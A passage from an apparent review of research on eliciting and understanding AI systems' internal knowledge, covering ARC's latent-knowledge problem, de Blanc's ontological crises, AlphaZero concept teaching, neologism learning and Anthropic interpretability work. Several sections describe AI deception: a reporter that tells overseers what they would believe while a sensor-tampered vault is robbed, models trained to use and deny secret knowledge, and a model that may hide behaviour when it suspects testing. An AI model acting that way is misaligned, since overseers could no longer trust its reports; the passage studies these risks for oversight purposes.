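Their main reason for hope is that a correct match might be obvious once somebody found it. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the program and a way to watch ourselves on video as it runs. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of it are us. They admit that they have no precise account of what a translation should do or why one should exist. The theorem about natural latents later gave a condition under which a translation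 must exist, but no way to train a network to find it.

### De Blanc's corridor

The problem was first described as one that could arise within a single AI. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that does not represent atoms as separate objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

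The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the room, not the thermometer reading, which the agent might manipulate. The owner of the vault has the same problem with her camera, because she cares about the diamond and the AI might manipulate the image.

His own approach was to look for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If the function *U* gives the value of each old state, then the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). To choose φ, he required that either model could stand in for the other. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the tables of probabilities for how an action changes the state in the old and the new model, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ the tables for what the agent sees in each state. With φ⁻¹ as a map in the opposite direction, the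 method looks for

*T*₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ *T*₀ φ and *A*₁ ≈ *A*₀ φ,

and the same with the models exchanged. In words, the agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and get nearly the answer that the new model gives directly.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second position with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. Only the right end keeps its value, so the agent still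 goes there, as most people would expect.

The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached it. If the goal had been the old third position, the new fourth position would have full value and the new middle position about half. It's much less clear that the programmers would have wanted this. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

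Christiano and his co-authors credit de Blanc's paper as the earliest account of the problem they know of, but they have a counterexample to its method. If someone tampers with the sensors so that an empty vault looks exactly like a full one, the state in the human model that best reproduces what people will see is a full vault. The map therefore translates the robbery as "the diamond is safe", which means de Blanc's criterion has selected a human simulator.

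### How much the owner has to know

ARC deliberately limited the problem to questions with a clear answer in human terms, so the AI does not have to teach people new concepts. The problem's wording also makes some strange cases easier, such as an AI that models the world only as shifting physical fields, with no chairs in its model. If someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because the ordinary account of chairs explains why it looks the same. If somebody secretly replaced it with an identical chair, the resemblance has a different cause, and the AI should say so.

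An AI's answers are odder when it has to translate what it knows into a mistaken theory. Suppose people blame flu on bad air, and ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and his co-authors think that an AI which knows about viruses should say bad air was present if a virus caused the illness, because something real produces the pattern people call bad air. If a poisoner caused it, the AI should say there was no bad air. These answers would help the guests tell an outbreak from a crime, but wouldn't tell them that washing their hands helps prevent infection.

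They argue that such answers may still be enough for safety. If people know that they are alive, healthy and not deceived about the basic facts, they can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. One objection is that somebody could corrupt those future selves in ways that no plain question would reveal. They give the example of a person who sees a ten-second advertisement and, through steps that each look normal to him, decides five years later to devote his life to making paperclips.

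Their tentative answer is to have the AI predict what he would have come to want after watching many other advertisements that seemed equally harmless. If almost no version of him wants paperclips, one who does is suspect. But an unusual outcome is not always a corrupted one. People might slowly lose their minds in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the one they evolved in, so going by the majority would mean trusting the people who had lost their minds. The AI would also need to know which conditions people are adapted to, so asking it plain questions about the present is not quite enough.

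### Formal explanations

Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC later turned to formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does, an idea that appears in an appendix to the 2021 work.

The appendix starts from the fact that both reporters can give consistent answers for different reasons. Suppose each reporter answers that the diamond is in the room after ten minutes and also after eleven. The direct translator's answers may agree because the predictor has a neuron for each fact and a strong connection between the two, while the human simulator's answers agree because it searched for a story that people would find coherent. If researchers could define exactly what counts as the reason for a network's behaviour, they could train a reporter to be consistent for the same kind of reason as the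 direct translator.

It is hard to say what should count as an explanation. Someone could run the whole network on many inputs, see that its answers are always consistent, and offer that as the explanation, but it would apply equally to both reporters. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the full calculation, and a messy enough network may not have one. Interpretability faces a similar difficulty. If one neuron tracks the diamond, researchers can read that neuron, but if "diamond" is an extremely complicated function of millions of neurons, a method flexible enough to find that function may also find one in a network that has no concept of a diamond.

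For developers who can't wait for a theory, Christiano and his co-authors suggested training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator will not report a theft that people would miss, so a lone warning probably comes from a reporter that is translating. The method fails if all the reporters are simulators, or if developers reward them for disagreeing or for raising alarms.

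### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Other groups, such as EleutherAI, took up the problem in real models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to know something, use it and deny knowing it. One of the models gives answers that fit a female user, but if she asks whether it knows her gender, it says no. A second language model, the auditor, then tries to guess the secret, using some techniques that rely only on the first model's text and others that examine its internal workings.

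In every setting tested, the most effective techniques were based on prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. To find out the user's gender, for instance, the experimenter might start the answer with words like "The user I am talking to is a". The model has learned to refuse direct questions, but often not to avoid finishing such a sentence.

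This is a test of concealment. Gender is a human concept, the model already has words for it, and the researchers planted the secret themselves. A human simulator, by contrast, isn't withholding a true sentence. If an experimenter made it begin with "The diamond is really", it would presumably continue with whatever a person who had watched the video would write. Prefilling therefore gives little evidence about whether people could recover knowledge that a system holds in its own concepts.

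An experiment on ontology would need a predictor that had developed concepts people don't share, perhaps by learning from raw sensor readings without any human writing. Researchers could train a reporter on the easy cases, tamper with the sensors in ways that the people labelling the data can't detect, and compare the reporter's answers with what really happened. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because researchers can only stage tampering that they understand, and a human simulator that checks for every flaw a person could think of would also pass.

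## Teaching chess grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without human examples. It started with the rules, played against itself, and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still read many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Those layers may hold concepts that players lack, or they may just drop information that the network no longer needs.

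In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The study is the most direct test so far of whether people can learn concepts from a system better than they are.

### Finding a concept inside the network

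AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network ranks the possible moves in a position and estimates who is winning. The search uses both outputs to explore many continuations and pick the best move.

Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. Each layer they used turns a position into a list of 16,384 numbers. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number, and the weighted sum measures how much of the concept is present.

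To find a direction, they compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones from the same position. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ the numbers after *t* moves of a worse one. They looked for the weights *v* with the smallest total size such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*,

leaving aside the useless solution in which every weight is zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred continuation and 5, 4 and 1 in the worse one. The third number is enough to tell them apart, so the weights could be 0, 0 and 1. Keeping the total small sets most weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant information.

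The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The later version was stronger by 75 Elo points, enough to score about 61% against the earlier one. Whatever explained their disagreement was therefore something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

This method needs no labels from people, so it avoids training on labels they may have got wrong. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, linked it to the hope that label-free methods might keep working on superhuman systems and so help with ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But the method doesn't explain what the directions it finds mean. The owner of the vault would learn that her AI uses a certain concept, but not whether that concept has anything to do with her diamond.

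### Filtering the candidates

Many of the directions were useless for teaching because they represented something every player knows or applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters to remove these.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers tried teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the best continuation from a worse one, and chose the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Versions trained on examples of a concept improved much more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought a version to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

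To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This measures what people know only indirectly, since a grandmaster can understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

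The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every thousand survived. The paper links the 97.6% figure to the need for a pupil that doesn't know the concept yet, so many of the rejected candidates may have been things that even early versions of AlphaZero knew. Any concept too difficult to teach would have been removed at the same stage, but how many there were can't be determined from the study, so the 97.6% shouldn't be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that nobody can learn.

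### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculated continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or last stage and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

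| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster used White's ninth move to put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, which gives the grandmaster's position except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

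That pawn matters a few moves later, after Black has castled. In AlphaZero's continuation, White lets Black take the queen and gets only a knight and a bishop for it. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, even though players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. Players sometimes give up a queen for an immediate attack, but here White just keeps developing pieces.

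In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn next to its own king. The grandmaster missed both moves and called the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept exploits an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, which describes a great deal of good chess, and they concede that the exact connection may not be clear. They also looked for links to concepts that already have names, and found some to "space" and "recapture". The grandmasters saw no labels or descriptions at any stage. If they learned the concept, they did so from examples alone, much as Goodwin's archaeologists learned to see features through practice. So people may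 not need a word for a concept in order to learn it. (Other researchers have tried to create new words for concepts like this.)

### How much the players learned

The scores are only weak evidence that the players learned these particular concepts. The researchers checked whether random positions would have taught the pupil networks as much, but they had no comparable control group for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong in this set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level always look for unobvious ideas and so would gain less from learning this. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, and two easy ones would account for the third player's entire gain.

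Performance rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error is difficult to reconcile with the other results. Given the changes above and a total gain of eleven puzzles, the ordinary standard error is at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about three times its standard error, whereas the reported figure would make it seven times. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

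Even after the lesson, the players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. An equally skilled overseer who vetoed every move she wouldn't have chosen would therefore reject about half of the best ones. She would probably do better if she looked at AlphaZero's continuation before deciding, since the grandmasters praised several ideas they had failed to find.

### Go after AlphaGo

Ordinary professional play in Go provides far more data. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move.

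In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

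The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. Korean players doing military service had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

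It is less clear how much of this is understanding. A player who memorises the program's moves will score well when a similar program grades them. Human moves have matched such programs' choices much more often since 2017. Go players also copied authorities long before strong programs existed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record. Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996, and it soon vanished from professional play.

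Beheim also analysed the openings of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance. This doesn't contradict the work of Shin and colleagues, because Beheim's main measures cover the first two moves of a game, where people and programs may already have agreed, and play can still improve a good deal in later moves.

### Passing a strategy on

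A more recent experiment included the control group that the chess study lacked. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had 1,155 people play a game of ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each move. People naturally avoid losses, but doing so yields at most 2,000 points. Anyone who accepts three early losses of 50 points each reaches a part of the network where moves earn 400, and can score up to 2,650. A learning program discovered this strategy in about five minutes of training.

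The players formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were programs. In later generations, each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, based on the players' scores and without knowing which were programs. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried for themselves.

In the groups without programs, one person out of 600 found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 groups that had included programs, and in nine of those groups it survived in every later generation, after the programs had gone. About 30% to 50% of the people in those later generations could describe the strategy in writing, although the descriptions were never passed on. They also applied it to networks they had not seen before, so they had learned more than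 a list of moves.

This is much stronger evidence that people learn from a machine's example than a study of four grandmasters can provide. But the strategy, accepting some losses early to win more later, is easy to put in ordinary words and used no concept that people lacked. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose a strategy that people could learn. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves proved too complex to learn and pass on. Like the chess study, theirs shows that some machine discoveries can be taught but doesn't estimate how many.

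### Why board games are a favourable case

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a fully visible board. AlphaZero may represent a chess position very differently from a grandmaster, but the pieces and legal moves are the same for both. The researchers could therefore teach by showing moves, without first building a shared language.

Games also have a clear result. The grandmasters knew AlphaZero was worth learning from before they understood any of its ideas, because it wins. In computer simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues found that a better strategy failed to spread when its rewards were too erratic for others to see that it was better. Someone who gets AI advice on a country's pension system might wait 30 years to find out whether the advice was good, and even then could not be sure what caused the outcome.

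Outside games, people have sometimes obtained an AI's results without learning its concepts. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that people have not yet gained new intuitions about proteins from its discoveries.

The players also didn't have to worry that AlphaZero was choosing examples to mislead them, because the researchers selected the examples and AlphaZero's training rewarded only the results of games. If one of its plans had been bad, everyone could have seen it lose the game. The owner of the vault lacks this protection because she sees only what her camera shows.

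## Finding words for concepts that people lack

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned from examples, without being given names for the concepts they were learning. Outside a game, people would often need words. For example, a doctor who wants to question an AI about a cause of illness, or warn her colleagues about it, needs a name for it. Philosophers have asked whether human language could incorporate an AI's concepts, and researchers have built tools that describe parts of a model's internal activity in words.

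### Contents that no human shares

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman named Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network, which has about 150,000 connections, and she asks what one number in the middle, 13,483, means about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that the same network could have guessed people's favourite films if the programmers had trained it on other data. Something about the network's history or use must therefore make "550" a credit score, but philosophers disagree about what.

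In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argued that AI systems could have contents that no human shares. (Metasemantics is the study of what makes a sign mean what it does.) Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and finds a crucial factor. It identifies this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a disease that nobody had noticed. But it could cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle to say even what kind of thing it was.

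In this example, people at least know that the AI is sorting things by whether they have the factor. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI that draws maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It might eventually mix distance, time and politics in a single diagram that nobody would recognise as a map.

Cappelen and Dever give two replies to Davidson's claim that evidence that something is a language always helps people translate it. First, people might see that a system sorts objects intelligently but have no categories of their own that sort the objects the same way. Second, Davidson's method relies on attributing beliefs and desires to the speaker, and an AI may not have them. Even a system that writes in English could use the words to mean something else.

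Cappelen and Dever describe their work as exploratory and claim only that alien contents are possible. In their first example, people might not lack the concept for long, because epidemiologists who studied the patients, the birds and the weather might learn to recognise the factor themselves.

### Bridging and integration

If no human sentence has the same content as the AI's output, strict translation is impossible. Cappelen and Dever propose two substitutes, which they call bridging and integration.

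In bridging, people pair the AI's content with content of their own that is close enough. For example, a description of a painting leaves out most of what the painting shows but conveys some of it. Where the contents don't overlap at all, people can pair them by function. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement translates it exactly. But "I am in pain" has much of the same function, and someone who interpreted every "ouch" that way would understand people quite well.

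To build a bridge like this, people have to know what role the AI's contents play. Cappelen and Dever give the example of an AI that guides the world economy by playing simulated games. People might interpret its outputs as probabilities over strategies in those games, because that would explain how well it steers the economy. By contrast, interpreting the arrangement of a rock's quartz crystals as "it's snowing" explains nothing about the rock.

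In integration, people acquire the AI's content. The simplest way is to coin a word, such as "gloobish", and define it as "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". People learn little more from this definition than they would from pointing at the light. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the AI only determining which feature that is. Most people use "quark" in roughly this way. They mean quarks, though they rely on physicists to know what quarks are.

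The difference would matter if developers retrained the AI and its light began to track something else. Under the simple definition, different things would count as gloobish, whereas under the other, the word would keep its meaning and the light would be wrong. Overseers need the second kind of word, because otherwise they can't say the AI has made a mistake. But Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can borrow meanings from an AI as they do from physicists. Deferring to someone may require thinking they know more about the subject, and an AI may not know things in the ordinary sense.

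They apply bridging to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being. An AI without the concept of injury can't follow this law as written. People could look for one of the AI's concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing, and attach the law to that. This is riskier than bridging "ouch", where a slightly wrong reading does little harm. A powerful system that follows a law about something close to injury could do great harm where the two differ.

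### Training a new word

A team at Google DeepMind has tried coining words for a real model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used the fact that a language model reads each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and changed nothing in the model except that word's numbers. For a quality such as flattery, the method works as follows:

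1. A stronger model answers 700 varied questions three times each, with instructions to flatter the user.
2. The researchers add "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap. The word starts with the embedding of a neutral word, such as "single".
3. Gradient descent adjusts the new embedding until Gemma, when it reads the request, gives the flattering answers a higher probability than its usual ones.

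They then tested the word on 100 other questions. The scores below measure how far the word moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0%) towards the training examples (100%). For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to 1.2 would score 100%.

| Quality of the answers | New word | Gemma's own description of the word | Best one-word synonym from Gemma |
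| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

New words also worked for four of the five more complicated concepts, such as things related to islands. For those four, Gemma did about as well with the new word as with an English description of the concept.

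The last two columns of the table show how well Gemma could explain the new words, though nobody had trained it to define them. The researchers asked it what each word meant, put its explanation into the request in place of the word, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the words themselves.

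One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They tried the same request on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, and the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since both models respond to it as if it meant "brief", though no person would use it that way.

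A description can also mislead people even when it changes the model's answers as intended. Gemma explained the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", often with missing words or random characters, but the training examples were just incorrect. Someone reading this explanation would expect gibberish and might not notice a fluent answer with a false date. A model that follows the explanation will still get a lot wrong, so the explanation could do well on the test.

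The researchers could describe all seven of these qualities in English before they began, so the experiments mostly show that people can convey a human concept to a model through a new word. Another experiment came closer to a model's own concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability, a quality with no obvious English description. They trained it together with words for "shorter" and "numerical", and could then ask for combinations of the three. Giving Gemma a few examples instead generally failed for this concept.

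Been Kim, one of the co-authors, and other researchers also proposed in 2025 that models should help people understand them. A model that can tell what its listeners already know could choose examples to suit them, which AlphaZero could not do for the grandmasters. But this requires a cooperative model. If developers reward explanations that satisfy people, the model may learn to give explanations that sound clear to them, much as ARC's human simulator gives answers that people would believe.

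### Turning internal states into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, describes a way to put a model's internal states into words without relying on the model's own account of itself. The method trains two copies of the model. The verbalizer receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, on the idea that a description good enough to rebuild the state must contain much of the state's information.

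They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Initial training on summaries that another Claude model wrote gets both copies to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training then raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. In a separate test on the open model Qwen, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.70 with a fifth of the data that Anthropic used to reach 0.75.

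The score doesn't reward descriptions that people can understand, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To look for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

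The descriptions have explained some behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal states referred to a Russian-speaking user long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers could also edit a description and use it to alter the model's state. When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of a half-finished rhyme, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

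But the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several points in a text is more likely to be true. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers can catch these mistakes by looking at the text the model was reading, but they have no such record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

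A good score can also come partly from quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version whose verbalizer reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions. This version scores about 0.8, and its descriptions repeat about 11 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scores 0.64. Much of an activation apparently reflects the last few words the model has read, so a description can recover that part by quoting them, without explaining anything.

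The most disputed use of the method is to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned one in its own text. The descriptions mentioned tests less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more often when they pushed the model's internal state towards the idea of a test.

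*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these checks do not show what the state means, since a state that tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. The objection is serious because the two readings imply different risks. A model that notices artificial wording may behave the same everywhere, but one that believes it is being tested may be hiding something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, not that it gives the right level.

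The method is also poorly suited to concepts that people lack. The verbalizer learns from summaries in ordinary English, and training penalises it for drifting from that style. This keeps the text readable but discourages the verbalizer from coining words or using existing ones in new senses. If an activation contained a distinction with no English name, the verbalizer would probably describe the nearest familiar thing or leave the distinction out. Anything it left out would be part of the 20% to 40% of the variance that the descriptions don't recover, which also includes many details that are merely tedious to put into words.

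### What a model is ready to say

Another Anthropic team asked which internal states a model could put into words itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says at that point or later in the text. A model processes text in layers. For each layer, they computed

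*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, *t*),

where *h* is the activation, *t* is a position in the text and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it picks out a general readiness to say a word and ignores effects that depend on one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*, and then by the table the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens.

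When a model reads "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also assigns each word a direction in the model's internal space. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, such swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in two of the three Claude models they tested and 54% in the third.

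The researchers found that only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once. They call the states that can be built from so few words the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity at any layer, but it plays a large part in reasoning. In one experiment, they located the representation of each question's hidden middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-space fixed.

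A lot of other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In one test, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, a model broke its lines at about the right length, although numbers appeared in the lens only when somebody asked how long a line was. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still conversed normally when the researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its higher-order abilities.

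The other 90% of a model's activity includes things familiar to people, such as Spanish grammar and the length of a line, which the model handles without being ready to name them. People also speak grammatically without being able to state most of the rules. The 10% is consistent with the 60% to 80% that the autoencoders recover, because the autoencoders describe anything an activation contains, including grammar and style, whereas the lens detects only words the model is ready to say.

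However, the lens can't reveal a concept that people have no word for, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token already in the vocabulary. This can cause trouble even with familiar concepts. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for small numbers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that doesn't match the words "two" and "three".

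### Distinctions without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal states that resist description, rather than for words. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. In their hypothetical example, one pattern becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that misleads the listener, an exception that changes how to read a law, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. People might call this "a broken expectation", but the model might be tracking something more precise.

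They support the possibility with an argument about counting:

1. Any way of dividing a model's possible internal states into two groups is a possible distinction.
2. If the number of possible states is infinite, the number of distinctions is a larger infinity, by a theorem of Georg Cantor. No list can contain them all, even a list that never ends.
3. People describe things with finite strings of symbols, and all possible finite strings do fit on an endless list.
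4. Some distinctions therefore have no finite description.

Real networks have a finite number of states, so step 2 doesn't strictly apply to them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and argue instead from the length of descriptions. *N* states allow 2ᴺ distinctions. A layer of only 100 units, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ states, and almost any single distinction between them would take about 10³⁰ bits to write down.

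The counting is correct, but it applies equally to a panel of 100 light switches. It shows that many distinctions are possible, but it doesn't show that a model uses any of the indescribable ones. Pierucci and colleagues say this too, and consider it an empirical question which distinctions trained models use.

The argument is weaker than this concession suggests. A real network makes every distinction it uses with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a file of those weights is a finite description of how it makes the distinction. Gemma's file holds about four billion numbers, vastly fewer than 10³⁰. So no real network could use a distinction that has no finite description, or only an impossibly long one. The distinctions that matter for oversight all have descriptions short enough for a computer to handle. People might still be unable to understand them, but counting can't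 show whether this is true.

Pierucci and colleagues also ask why researchers keep finding familiar distinctions when so many others are possible, and compare this to Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens. They answer that with most methods, researchers start with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and then look for it inside the model. The lens and the autoencoders are similarly biased because they produce only human words. This bias weakens the evidence that models think mostly in human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

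Their remedy is to locate and test a representation before interpreting it. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many prompts, then strengthen or remove it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They would compare the result with equally large random changes to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. They would repeat the test on new data, since a search through thousands of patterns will turn up some striking effects by chance. They would also map which other representations lie close to the pattern, and only then try to describe it. A pattern that stayed stable while every description of it failed would be a good candidate for a concept that people lack.

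The last criterion is the hardest to apply. A description may fail because people can't grasp the distinction, or because nobody has thought of the right description yet. A physician in 1600 would have failed to describe infection, which schoolchildren now understand. The programme could therefore find representations worth studying that nobody can currently explain, but it couldn't establish that they are beyond human understanding.

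### Meaning or effects

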